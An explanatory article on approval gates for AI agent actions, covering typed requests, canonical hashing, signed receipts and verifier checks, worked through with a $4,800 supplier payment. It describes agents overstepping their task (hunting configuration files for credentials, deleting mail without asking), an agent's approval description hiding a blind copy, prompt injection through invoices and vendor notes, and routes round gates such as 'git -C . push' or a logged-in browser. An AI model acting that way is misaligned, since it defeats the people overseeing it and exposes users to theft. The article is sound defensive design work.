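# Human approval as a control on AI agent actions: typed requests, verified responses and the limits of human review

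## What an approval gate is and where it can fail

An approval gate is a point at which software holds an AI agent's action until a decision on it arrives, usually from a person. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as sending email, editing files, running commands or paying bills. The agent's operator chooses which actions to put behind a gate, and the software shows the reviewer what the agent proposes to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found gates of this kind in 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined.

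Inside an agent, a language model does the reasoning and an ordinary program, the harness, does everything else. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop: the model reasons about the situation, picks an action, reads the result and reasons again, until it judges the task complete or finds that it cannot go on. Each action is a tool call, a request to run one named operation with given arguments. Developers declare each tool in a fixed format, so the harness can read the call without interpreting prose. The model only writes the request, for example to move money or delete a file. The harness then runs it or doesn't, and the approval gate sits between the request and its execution.

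Most tool calls don't need an approval gate. An agent that had to ask before opening each document would be of little use, so designers reserve the gate for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, or that affect money, data or other people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions similarly, by whether they can be reversed and how much damage they do if wrong. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, gives the examples of payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. In SemaClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents built by Zhu and colleagues, tools that stay within the agent's own workings, such as a search of its memory, run freely, while tools that reach outside need approval each time by default. This rule is easier to program, but it also stops many harmless calls.

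### One payment through the gate

Suppose a company's accounts agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and pays them through a payment tool. It finds a $4,800 invoice from a regular supplier and writes a tool call. The call names the payment operation and gives the supplier, invoice number, amount and receiving bank account as arguments. The company wants a person to approve every payment.

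Frameworks differ in the details of what happens next. The version in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, is typical:

1. Before running the call, the harness checks it against an approval rule. The rule can cover every use of a tool or depend on the arguments, so the company could have gated only payments above $1,000.
2. If the rule applies and nobody has decided yet, the harness records a pending approval in place of the payment. The run pauses.
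3. The harness hands the pending approval to the company's own application, along with a saved copy of the run's state. The application shows a person the request.
4. The person approves or rejects, and the application writes the decision into the saved state.
5. The harness picks up the same run where it stopped. After an approval it makes the payment. After a rejection it sends the model a message saying so.

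The saved state lets a person take their time. Cloudflare's version can hold an expense claim for months without keeping the agent running. A company may have many agents waiting for approval at once, and SemaClaw gives each request its own identifier so that each answer reaches the right action.

For step 5, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to resume the paused run rather than start a new turn in the conversation. If the application instead sent the model a message saying "approved, go ahead", the model would write the payment call again, and the new call could have a different account number. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents in large companies, prevents this by storing a snapshot of the complete call and running that snapshot after approval, so the parameters can't change in between.

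After a rejection, the model receives the refusal and may propose another action. This can be helpful, such as asking the supplier for a corrected invoice, or unhelpful, such as trying the payment again in two halves. The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. For agents that do security work, OpenAI advises failing closed, which means blocking the action when an answer is missing, late or invalid. Cloudflare's sample code waits seven days for an expense approval and then stops with an error. If the accounts agent fails closed, the payment is late, which the company can put right with an apology, whereas a wrong payment may be impossible to recover.

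### An instruction to ask is not a gate

Instead of using an approval gate, the company could have written "always ask me before paying anyone" in the agent's prompt. On most days, the agent would still request approval and someone would give it before the payment went out. But whether to request approval would be left to the model, and nothing outside the model would hold the payment, so any payment call it wrote without requesting approval would run.

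Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program enforces the permission rules whatever the model does. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows. Wang and colleagues write that relying on written rules that depend on the model's own compliance is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

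An instruction to ask first can fail in ordinary ways. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task the harness cuts or summarises the earlier conversation to make room. Zhu and colleagues point out that this can remove a constraint the user stated at the start, with no sign that anything has gone wrong. The model may also treat a small payment as exempt, or text in a document may persuade it not to ask. One agent that had been told to ask first deleted mail from its user's inbox anyway. An enforced gate doesn't rely on the model to remember the rule, because the harness checks every payment call against it.

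### Three questions behind one click

Clicking "approve" adds a single line to the log, with a name and a time. Whether that line should reassure the company depends on three things the log doesn't distinguish.

An approval gate can fail when the request leaves out part of the action that will run. Suppose the $4,800 invoice is a forgery that copies the real supplier's layout but substitutes a thief's bank account. The agent's tool call contains the thief's account number, but the reviewer's screen shows only "Pay supplier invoice, $4,800?" The reviewer knows the supplier, was expecting a bill of about that size, and approves. Reading the screen more carefully would not have helped, because the account number wasn't on it. Cloudflare advises developers to show people all the arguments of a call, but Wang and colleagues found products whose default prompt asked for permission without giving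 any context for the action.

An approval gate can fail when the reviewer's answer doesn't control what runs. A reviewer may notice a strange account number and click "reject", but the payment still goes through if a programmer connected both buttons to the same next step. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, and 4 of the 59 they could compare carried out the action after a rejection. An approval can also become outdated before the action runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice whose vendor is blocked after someone has approved the payment. The approval should no longer count, but a harness that stores only "approved" will still pay. This risk grows with the wait, and is greater in designs such as *Agent-First Tool API*, where the agent can do other tasks while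 the request is pending and may itself change the facts the approval was based on.

Deng and colleagues also require that work a person has approved gets done. If the harness loses an approved payment, no money is stolen, but the supplier still doesn't receive its $4,800, and a company that sees this happen often enough will be tempted to remove the gate.

Even when the request shows the true destination and the software would obey a rejection, the reviewer can judge badly. Someone who has approved thirty payments since lunch might glance at the supplier's name and approve a forgery, which the software would then carry out even if it worked perfectly. How often reviewers miss problems varies with the task and the setting, but the rate can be very high. In the study behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands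 planted among their prompts.

These problems should be kept separate because their remedies have little in common. Engineers can test whether the request matches the call and whether a rejection stops the call, and they can fix any faults they find. A reviewer's attention varies with the hour and the number of earlier prompts, and researchers can measure it only through experiments and records of real use. Work on one problem also does nothing to solve the others. For example, training the accounts staff to spot forged invoices won't help if the screen hides the account number.

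### Sandboxes, standing rules and later review

Products usually combine approval with other controls, and people often call the combination "permissions". One such control is a sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, on the company's coding agent Codex, separates what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files, from when it must stop and ask. Teaching slides from UT Austin make the same distinction with the questions "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" A sandbox keeps working even when the agent is badly confused, but if the agent's job is to pay invoices, the sandbox can't block forged ones while allowing genuine ones.

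A standing rule is a decision made in advance for a class of actions: allow, ask or never. Claude Code, for instance, checks first for rules that forbid the call, then for rules that require asking, then for rules that allow it. Only the "ask" rules lead to a gate. If the company had a rule allowing payments under $5,000 to known suppliers, the $4,800 payment would go out without review.

In after-the-fact review, the agent acts and a person then inspects the result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as an alternative to approval beforehand. It suits work that people can undo, such as edits to a document with saved earlier versions. A bank transfer may be hard to reverse, so reviewing it afterwards mostly shows where the money went. That information is still useful, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes keeping logs of the agent's actions alongside the sandbox and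 the approvals.

### What a gate can catch, and what goes around it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* classifies the reasons an agent might do something dangerous, with examples from the company's incident log. Some dangerous actions are honest mistakes, as when an agent assumes a shared resource is a test copy that nobody else uses. Similarly, the accounts agent might pay an invoice twice because it arrived in two emails.

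Some unwanted agent actions start from a misread instruction. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused versions of some code, and the agent set out to delete the copies on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones. *CHEQ* (2025), which proposes a standard way for people to confirm tool calls, also opens with the hazard of misreading.

Agents can also take actions beyond their task. One agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. An accounts agent would be doing the same sort of thing if it paid the $4,800 invoice when asked only to check it.

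The remaining everyday hazard is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, the attacker might add a line of small print to the invoice telling any AI system that processes it to use "updated" bank details. Anthropic also lists as a hazard a model pursuing its own goal, which the company said it wasn't seeing in practice at the time.

The advantage of an approval gate is that it holds a payment whichever of these hazards led the agent to propose it. But the reviewer still has to notice something wrong, and some hazards leave much less evidence on the screen than others. A reviewer can spot a planted account number by comparing it with the supplier's records. A duplicate payment looks normal unless the reviewer remembers the earlier one or looks it up. Anthropic observes that overeager actions are tricky to catch because they resemble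 reasonable problem-solving.

An approval gate covers only the actions that pass through it. OpenAI warns developers that automatic tool checks run only on the tools they are attached to. In Claude Code, a rule against the command `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic tells users that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The accounts agent could have a similar gap if its payment tool sits behind a gate but the agent also controls a web browser that is logged in to the company's bank. It could then pay the $4,800 through the bank's website without anyone being asked to approve the payment. To close that gap, the company needs credential confinement, which means keeping the bank password or payment key out of the agent's reach so that it can pay only through the gate.

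## Typed requests: fixing what the person is asked to approve

The easiest way to ask for approval is to have the agent describe what it is about to do in a sentence, but that description comes from the same model that chose the action. If the model has misunderstood its instructions, the description can be wrong in the same way, or vague enough to hide the mistake.

Rosenberg, White and Jennings give two examples in *CHEQ*. In the first, a user has a long discussion with a travel-booking agent about whether to fly business class or coach, then types "go ahead and book it". The user wants coach, but the model takes the conversation to mean business class, calls the airline's booking tool, and buys a ticket the user can't afford. If the agent had first asked, "Shall I book the flight we discussed?", the user would have said yes with coach in mind, and the business-class ticket would have been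 recorded as approved. In the second example, a banking agent gets an account number wrong and sends the user's money to the wrong account. A request reading "Transfer $500 to your savings account?" would match what the user had asked for and not reveal the error.

An agent that an attacker has taken over can describe a different action from the one it requests. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested this with 15 language models acting as reviewers. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address. Its description left out the copy but was otherwise accurate, and all 15 models approved. When the researchers showed the models a card that software had built from the tool call, all 15 refused. Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% of the time when shown the agent's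 description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card and none when shown the description. Most of those refusals came from placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of the message, and excluding those refusals would lower the figure to about 2%.

No people took part, so these numbers don't measure how many bad requests a person would catch from a good card. The failures with descriptions are easier to generalise to human reviewers, because the description didn't mention the blind copy. One harmful request had exactly the same description as a harmless one.

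### The fields of a payment request

A typed request replaces the agent's sentence with fixed fields that software can fill in and check. For the accounts agent's $4,800 payment, it might look like this:

| Field | In this request | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Send payment | Approving a payment when the call does something else, such as changing a supplier's bank details |
| Arguments | $4,800.00, invoice 2291 | A summary that rounds, omits or misstates a value |
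| Target | Full account number and account holder | Paying the right supplier's name at the wrong account |
| Facts | $25 transfer fee, arrives tomorrow | Agreeing to a cost that isn't in the call |
| Reversibility | The bank can't recall it | Treating a permanent action like a draft |
| Rule | "All payments need approval", version 3 | Checking the wrong thing, or approving under an outdated rule |
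| Evidence | Invoice, purchase order, supplier record | Judging from memory |
| Permitted decisions | Approve, reject, edit | Software reading "OK, but check the account first" as a yes |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | Using an old approval after the facts have changed |
| One-time number | A long random number | Using one approval to pay twice |

The agent shouldn't write any of these entries in the request. The harness can copy the operation, arguments and target from the tool call, since that is what will run. The bank supplies the facts, and the company's own systems supply the rest. If the agent chose the evidence, it could cite a forged invoice as evidence for paying it.

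The list of arguments has to be complete. The sample request in *CHEQ* gives a flight number, a date, a price of $1,200 and a note that this is the overnight flight from Newark to Madrid, but it doesn't give the cabin. The format was designed with the user who wanted coach in mind, yet that user would have had to infer the cabin from the price. Kodathala and colleagues guard against omissions by having each tool declare a closed list of arguments. Their software refuses a call that contains any others, and the card shows every argument in the call. A closed list still isn't enough if the airline treats the cabin as optional and picks one itself, so the request then has to state, as a fact, which cabin the airline will use.

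The target should have its own field because it is usually what an attacker wants to change. Kodathala and colleagues count every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target and list them all in the card's title, so a blind-copied recipient appears next to the intended one.

Reversibility is harder to find in existing formats. The sample request in CHEQ has no field for it. Kodathala and colleagues label each action as a read, write, deletion, payment and so on, which lets a reviewer guess whether it can be undone. A company would do better to fill in the field itself for each tool, because the answer depends on details such as whether the bank can recall a payment.

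When a request names the rule that triggered it, the reviewer can see why approval is needed. A payment that needs approval because the account is new calls for a different check from one that needs it because the amount is large. The format for signed approvals proposed in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) also records a fingerprint of the rule's text, so an approval under one version of the rule doesn't count under another, even if the rule has kept its name.

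Evidence has no standard form either. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, point out that a tool protocol can expose a customer's record without defining how that record becomes evidence in a human review. For the $4,800 payment, the most useful evidence is probably the account number from the supplier's record, shown next to the one in the call so that the reviewer can compare them without opening another program.

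Schrock's sample request expires after 15 minutes, which leaves little time for the facts to change but would be too short for the expense claims that Cloudflare's software can hold for months. The one-time number distinguishes requests that are the same in almost every other field, such as two monthly rent payments. Without it, an approval of October's rent might also pass for November's. Schrock requires at least 128 random bits and doesn't accept a timestamp alone as proof that an approval is new.

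### Turning the action into a fingerprint

The company also needs a way to refer to this exact payment, so that nobody can move the approval to another one. Programs do this with a hash, a short fingerprint that they compute from the bytes of the data. But the same data can be written as bytes in many ways. One program may put the amount before the currency and another may put it after, or one may add a space. A person would read these versions as the same payment, but their hashes would not match.

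Schrock solves this by fixing the byte form first. Adapted to the accounts agent, the procedure has four steps.

1. The software writes the action as a structured record, which Schrock calls an Action Object:

```json
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "payment.send",
  "target": { "system": "bank.example", "resource": "invoice/2291" },
  "parameters": { "amount": "4800.00", "currency": "USD", "account": "40718826" },
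  "initiator": "accounts-agent",
  "policy_id": "all-payments@v3",
  "requested_at": "2026-12-01T14:05:00Z"
}
```

2. It converts the record to a canonical form, meaning the one permitted way of writing that data. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an existing internet specification, removes optional spaces and line breaks, sorts the field names and prescribes how to write each value. The result here begins `{"action_type":"payment.send","ep_version":"1.0"` whatever order the fields were in before.
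3. It runs those bytes through the hash function SHA-256, which returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. In symbols, h = SHA-256(JCS(A)), where A is the action and JCS is the canonicalization. The same action always gives the same h. Changing one digit of the account number gives an unrelated h, and the function's designers meant it to be infeasible to find two inputs that share one.
4. Any program that receives the request repeats steps 2 and 3 on the record it was given. If its result differs from the h in the request, it refuses the request.

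The software puts h into a second record, the Authorization Context, along with the rule's fingerprint, the approver's identifier, the one-time number, the expiry time and the address of the system that should act on the approval. It then canonicalizes and hashes this record, and the approver signs the resulting hash. The signature therefore covers both the action and the conditions on its approval.

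Small differences between programs can break this scheme. Python writes the decimal number 4800.0 as "4800.0" and JavaScript writes it as "4800", so the two would compute different fingerprints for the same payment. Kodathala and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, where three of five sample numbers would hash differently in another language. This mismatch blocks a legitimate action, which is the safer way to fail. Schrock's draft writes amounts as text and rejects decimal numbers. It also rejects records with two fields of the same name, since one program might read the first "amount" and another the last.

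Canonicalization at this level standardizes how programs write the data, but not what the data means, so "4800" and "4800.00" still count as different amounts when compared as text. *CAVA* (2026), a proposed system for governing agents, computes its fingerprint from a reconstruction of what the action does, because a rule tied to particular text can miss the same action written differently, as in the earlier example of `git push` and `git -C . push`. Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026) adds similar steps before hashing, such as filling in default values and replacing synonyms with a fixed vocabulary. Kodathala and colleagues expand file paths to their full form and put email addresses in lower case.

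How readily software should treat differently written requests as the same depends on whether the reviewer approved or rejected the first one. If it fails to match two spellings of an approved payment, the reviewer only has to answer a second request, but if the payment was rejected, the agent may be able to submit it again. For approvals, the bigger danger is merging too much. Software that ignored capitalisation in file names would treat two different files on a Linux computer as one, and permission to delete the first would also cover the second.

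### The agent's stated reason

An agent may have something useful to tell the reviewer. In Schrock's example, the agent writes "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary", which at least directs attention to the new account. But an attacker could persuade the agent to write "The supplier confirmed the new account by phone" in the same space.

Schrock keeps the reason but limits it. The agent must choose one of six triggers: the action can't be undone, it is too large for the agent to take alone, the agent is unsure, the case has no precedent, the agent lacks the authority, or a fixed rule required approval and none of the other five applies. If a rule required approval, the request names it. The agent can then add up to 280 characters in its own words.

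The agent's reason for a payment goes in the Authorization Context, not the Action Object, so the payment has the same fingerprint whatever reason the agent gives. The approver's signature covers both the Action Object and the Authorization Context. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company can prove which reason was in the request the approver signed.

No part of the system may treat the agent's reason for its request as true. The approver's program must show the reason as plain text, without links, labeled as the agent's unverified claim. Software that applies the company's rules must not use it to raise a limit or skip an approver. When a payment needs two approvers, both must receive the same reason, because a dishonest approval service could otherwise show each of them a different one.

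Whether to show the agent's explanation at all is still open to argument. *Faramesh* discards it before deciding on an action. Kodathala and colleagues keep it in a collapsed box, and they tested the effect of removing it on a simulated reviewer who always believes the agent's text. When the agent lied, 54% of attacks got past this reviewer, both on a card the agent had written and on one that software had built but that included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. For the 15 language models, however, removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions each.

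The simulated reviewer was designed to be gullible, so the result shows how much a company could lose if its staff behave that way, but not how many do. A false explanation can do the most damage when a payment goes to a new account, so for these payments it seems sensible to hide the reason until the reviewer has looked at the account number.

### CHEQ, signed receipts and MCP forms

A third format, already part of many agent products, comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. MCP's *Elicitation* specification lets a tool's server send the user a form during a task. The form is generally meant to collect missing information, but it can also be used for approvals.

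| | *CHEQ* | Schrock | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the request | The service that will carry out the action | An approval service between agent and approver | The tool's server |
| Who displays it | A confirmation server that the user trusts | A signing program under the approver's control | The user's AI application |
| What the fields describe | The action, with explanations for people | The action and the conditions on its approval | The user's answer |
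| Structure | A list of named values with descriptions | Nested records, up to 64 levels | One flat list of simple values |

When an agent tries to book a flight under CHEQ, the airline's server replies that the booking needs confirmation and returns a set of web addresses. The user's app opens one of them to reach the confirmation server, where the user logs in and sees a request that the airline has written and signed. The user's decision goes straight back to the airline, so the model can't alter the request or the decision.

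In the accounts example, the bank would write the request. It knows its own fee and who holds the receiving account, but it hasn't seen the purchase order and doesn't know which company rule triggered the review. A service inside the company would know the order and the rule, but not the fee or the account holder. A complete request for the $4,800 payment needs fields from both, and neither draft describes how to combine them. Kumaresan (2026), in *counter-sign*, proposes that the agent itself write and sign a statement of the action. That gives a reliable record of what the agent proposed, but the agent is the party least able to vouch that the proposal matches what the user wanted.

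MCP forms apply types to the user's answer rather than to the action being approved. The form's schema, a machine-readable list of fields and their types, sets out what the user may enter, such as a number or a choice from a list. A free-text message describes the form's purpose. Software can therefore check that the answer is a valid yes or no without any information about the payment. Kodathala and colleagues sent two payments through MCP's official Python software, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. The two approval requests were identical byte for byte, and both payments ran after the user accepted. The software also passed on, unchanged, a server message containing 400 invisible characters.

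A careful developer could pre-fill the form with the amount and the account number, though the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification doesn't require it. Forms are deliberately limited to simple values so that applications can display them easily. One payment would fit, but a batch of 30 wouldn't, because the schema doesn't allow a list of records. MCP forbids using forms for secrets and payment credentials, and requires the server to send the user to a web page instead. MCP does handle the permitted decisions well, because it separates "accept", "decline" and "cancel", so closing the window doesn't count as a refusal or as consent.

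The formats also differ in standing. MCP is a published specification whose current version dates from July 2026. The other two are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets internet standards. *CHEQ* first appeared in July 2025 and was reissued under a slightly different name that October. It expired in April 2026, and the IETF lists the October text as the latest. The second draft is an individual submission by Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc., with no IETF group behind it. It went through six new versions between early July and mid-August 2026, when version 12 came out. Schrock intends the newest version to become an IETF standard, whereas the July one was meant only to inform, and its details are likely to keep changing.

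### Showing the reviewer the same action

A correct fingerprint shows that two programs are referring to the same payment. But the reviewer can't read a fingerprint and has to rely on a screen. If the screen shows $4,800 going to the supplier while the record contains a thief's account number, the reviewer will validly sign a payment to the thief.

Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the design. The July version claimed that any gap between what the screen showed and what ran could be proved afterwards, but the August version withdrew that claim. The receipt contains the action the approver signed, but by itself it can't show what was on the screen at the time.

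The draft offers several partial remedies. The approver's program must build its display from the exact record behind the fingerprint, not from a separate description. For high-value actions, the company fixes the layout in advance and includes it in the rule's fingerprint. Above a limit the company sets, the amount and payee must also appear on a second display that the approval service doesn't control, such as a message from the bank to the approver's phone. Schrock also lets a request include a fingerprint of the display itself. This ties the displayed text to the action, but it can't prove that a compromised computer showed that text on the screen.

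Software that hasn't been compromised can also get the display wrong. The Agent Payments Protocol, Google's format for purchases by agents, ties an approval to the merchant's unique identifier. When Kodathala and colleagues read its sample code, they found that the approval card instead shows the merchant's name, which the merchant chooses, so two different payees could look the same to the person approving. Schrock's sample has a similar problem. To protect privacy, it stores a hash of the receiving account number instead of the number itself, and an approver can't compare a hash with a supplier's record. The signing program would also need the real number, and would have to check that the number's hash matches the stored one.

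Kodathala and colleagues also set rules for the card's text. Their software puts values in quotation marks and labels their types, so that the word "true" and the setting *true* look different. It makes invisible characters visible, because an attacker can use thousands of them to push the harmful end of a command off the screen. It shows names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the card, so that they can't be mistaken for official labels. These rules are still needed when a phone's passkey signs the approval after a fingerprint or PIN check, because the passkey signs whatever the page passes to it without displaying it.

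### Precedents in crypto wallets and bank payments

Cryptocurrency users have faced this problem for years. Ethereum users approve actions by signing messages with a private key, and wallets once showed many of these messages as long strings of characters that users could not interpret. A 2017 proposal, EIP-712, introduced typed messages. An application sends named fields with declared types, such as a recipient and an amount, and the wallet can show them in readable form before the user signs. The signature covers the types, the values and a description of the application, which stops another application from reusing the signature. Each application must still prevent the same message from being used twice, as the one-time number does in the payment request. EIP-712 also relies on an accurate display, and thieves robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025 by tampering with one.

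European payment law has a narrower version of the same idea. For remote payments, a 2018 EU regulation requires the bank to link the authentication code to the amount and the payee. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise it, the payer must see both while approving, and changing either invalidates the code. A thief who obtained a code for the $4,800 payment couldn't use it to send the money elsewhere.

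Amount and payee work well for bank transfers because they cover most of what can go wrong, but an agent's other actions are harder to reduce to two fields. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer with assumed rates of oversight and an agent that described its actions honestly. When the approval card showed only payee and amount, 20% of attacks got through, compared with 6% when it showed everything. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the main reason for the gap doesn't. An injected email can do its damage in the subject, the body or an extra recipient, and a card limited to payee and amount would show none of these.

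### When the history makes the action wrong

Even a complete and faithfully displayed request describes only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

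Hossain and colleagues record which data went into each file and show its origin next to the user's original instruction, rather than adding more fields about the email, which wouldn't help much. They tested this design with volunteers.

The accounts agent could produce the same kind of request. Suppose it reads a forged email announcing new bank details and updates the supplier's record, which the company lets it do without approval. It later requests the $4,800 payment. The request shows the full account number, and the evidence field shows the supplier's record with the same number. The reviewer compares the two as instructed and approves the payment.

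## Verified responses: checks between the answer and the action

Suppose the accounts agent submits one request to pay three suppliers, and the reviewer types "yes, but not the second one". A colleague would understand, but software that only looks for "yes" would pay all three. Software that also looks for "second" could still skip the wrong payment if the screen sorts payments by amount and the harness stores them by due date. The company could let the model interpret the reply, but then the model that proposed the payments would also decide which ones the reviewer had allowed.

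*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a stricter rule, used in a platform for agents that do scientific research. The platform accepts only a structured choice, a choice's position in the exact list it showed, or a choice's exact name. It never searches a reply for a word that sounds like consent, because wrongly accepting an ambiguous answer about an irreversible action does more harm than asking again. If it can't accept an answer, the run stays paused.

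Short replies can also do more than the reviewer intends. In the agent-building toolkit described in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, "y", "yes" and the value true all approve a tool call. Developers can also switch on a "trust" option, which lets a reply of "t" approve the call and every later call to the same tool in that session. A reviewer who typed "t" for the $4,800 payment would also approve any later payment in the session, to any account. Developers can exclude a tool from this option, and a payment tool is an obvious candidate.

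### Approve, reject, edit or expired

A typed response limits the reviewer to defined decisions and puts any details in fields that software can check. For the three suppliers, the form would have a separate decision for each payment. For the $4,800 payment on its own, there are four possible responses:

| Response | Where it comes from | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The reviewer | The software checks the approval before paying |
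| Reject | The reviewer | The payment doesn't run, and the agent gets the reason |
| Edit | The reviewer, with new values for named fields | The software treats the result as a new payment |
| Expired | The software's clock, at 5 p.m. | The payment doesn't run, and the agent learns that nobody decided |

*Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling and recording what agents do, treats a timeout as a rejection. That blocks the payment, which is what matters most. The log should still record timeouts and rejections separately, because the agent can reasonably ask again after a timeout but should first change something after a rejection. *Agent-First Tool API* helps the agent decide what to change by returning the approver's reason with the refusal.

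In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), "accept" means the user submitted the form, and "decline" means the user explicitly refused. "Cancel" means the question ended without a choice, for example because the user closed the window, clicked outside it or pressed Escape, or because the browser failed to load. The specification suggests offering alternatives after a decline and asking again later after a cancel. It has no separate response for silence, so a server that sends a question about a payment needs its own time limit.

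An "accept" response is easy to misread as "yes". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide for Python developers gives the example of a tool that shows a yes/no form before deleting a folder. A user who picks "no" and presses "Submit" sends back an "accept" with a "no" inside it. A tool that checked only for "accept" would delete the folder even though the user chose "no", so the sample code handles four outcomes. MCP also lets servers fill in default values. A payment form shouldn't have "approve" already selected, because someone who presses Enter to dismiss it could send $4,800.

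If the user's application doesn't support questions, the Python software raises an error, and the developer has to decide what the tool does. A payment tool should fail closed, meaning it doesn't make the payment.

### Eight checks on one payment

An approval must pass a verifier, software outside the agent that checks the response before the action may run. Schrock's draft for signed approvals includes most of the checks below. The others come from MCP and designs that recheck the facts after approval.

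1. The response has a valid form. If a client sends "maybe" for a yes/no field, MCP's Python software rejects it before the payment tool's own code runs. It also rejects an "accept" that arrives without the form's contents.
2. The response answers a request that is still waiting. Otherwise an approval meant for a $48 stationery bill could release the $4,800 payment, or a late answer could revive a request that the company had withdrawn.
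3. The approver is genuine and may approve this payment. The verifier checks the signature against a register of approvers' keys and roles. This stops a forged approval, and also a real one from an employee whose limit is $1,000.
4. The approver isn't the proposer. The verifier compares their identifiers, so the agent can't approve a payment under its own. An agent that stole a person's approval key could sign as that person and pass this check, so approvers' keys must stay out of its reach.
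5. The approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it before. Schrock requires both the signature and the execution to fall within the approval's time window, so a payment approved at 4:50 can't run at 5:10. An old approval can't pay the same bill again.
6. The payment about to run has the approved hash. The verifier computes the hash from the call itself, so it catches an account number that changed after the reviewer saw it.
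7. The rule is still the same version. If the company decides at 3 p.m. that payments above $4,000 need two approvers, one approval from 2:20 is no longer enough.
8. The conditions for paying still hold. The company's account still contains $4,800, the supplier isn't on a blocklist, and nobody has paid the invoice by another route.

A failed check blocks the payment.

The check on the approver is only as reliable as the register of keys. If an approver's key stays on the approver's phone, the company that runs the approval service can't forge a signature. But if that company also controls the register, it could add its own key under the approver's name. To prevent this, Schrock wants either the approver's employer to sign the register, or an administrator or several existing approvers to sign each new entry. The register also has to be current. Schrock designed the receipts so that anyone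 can verify them without a network connection, but an offline check can't reveal that the employer has since revoked the approver's key.

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that whoever proposes an action can't also approve it. Schrock's draft checks this by comparing the approver's identifier with the initiator's, but the initiator is usually the agent. If a dishonest clerk tells the accounts agent to pay a fake invoice and then approves the payment, the check passes because the two identifiers differ. To prevent this, the company must also record who gave the agent the task and bar that person from approving the payment. With a personal assistant agent, the same person normally assigns the task and approves the action, so the check only stops the agent from approving actions under its own identifier.

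A company can require two or more approvers for large payments, and under Schrock's draft the payment can't run if any required signature is missing. Schrock acknowledges that this won't stop two employees who collude, one employee registered under two names, or an approver who is being threatened. The requirement does leave signed evidence of who approved.

Some designs handle changed conditions by running all the checks again. In *Faramesh*, a person's approval changes the recorded state, and the software then evaluates the action again instead of releasing it directly. *Right to History* sends an approved action back through all its checks, since the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. It adds one marker to keep the rule that required approval from requiring it again, and another to keep the system from setting aside the cost twice.

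A short gap remains between the last check and the payment. A database can lock its records until a change is complete, but the company can't lock its bank balance from outside, so the bank has to refuse the payment if the money has gone.

The verifier must also mark the approval as used before it acts. If it pays first, a crash before it marks the approval would leave one that could be used to pay again. *Beyond Approved Actions* describes software that claims the approval in one indivisible step before sending anything, so a second copy of the program finds it already used. A crash can then waste an approval and require the reviewer to approve again, which is a much smaller problem than a second payment. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, follows the same rule and includes a theorem that each approval permits at most one call, even if the tool then fails. The theorem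 assumes that every call passes through the check.

### Edits, retries and earlier decisions

A reviewer who knows that the supplier owes the company a $500 credit may change the amount to $4,300. This creates a different payment with a different hash. The software in *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) records three hashes for an edit: those of the original, the change and the result. It applies the change by a fixed procedure before it records the decision, and only the result may run. Any later alteration invalidates the approval.

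The company's rules must also run again on the edited payment. Raising the amount to $12,000 might exceed the reviewer's limit, and a new account number might trigger a rule about unfamiliar accounts. MCP's Python guide applies the same principle in a restaurant booking example, where the tool checks that the user's new date has a free table before it books. An edit also mixes the roles of proposer and approver. A reviewer who types in a new account number has in effect proposed the payment, so a change of account probably deserves a second approver.

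Retries raise a different problem. Suppose the verifier sends the $4,800 payment to the bank and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The bank may or may not have paid, so sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice, and doing nothing could leave the supplier unpaid.

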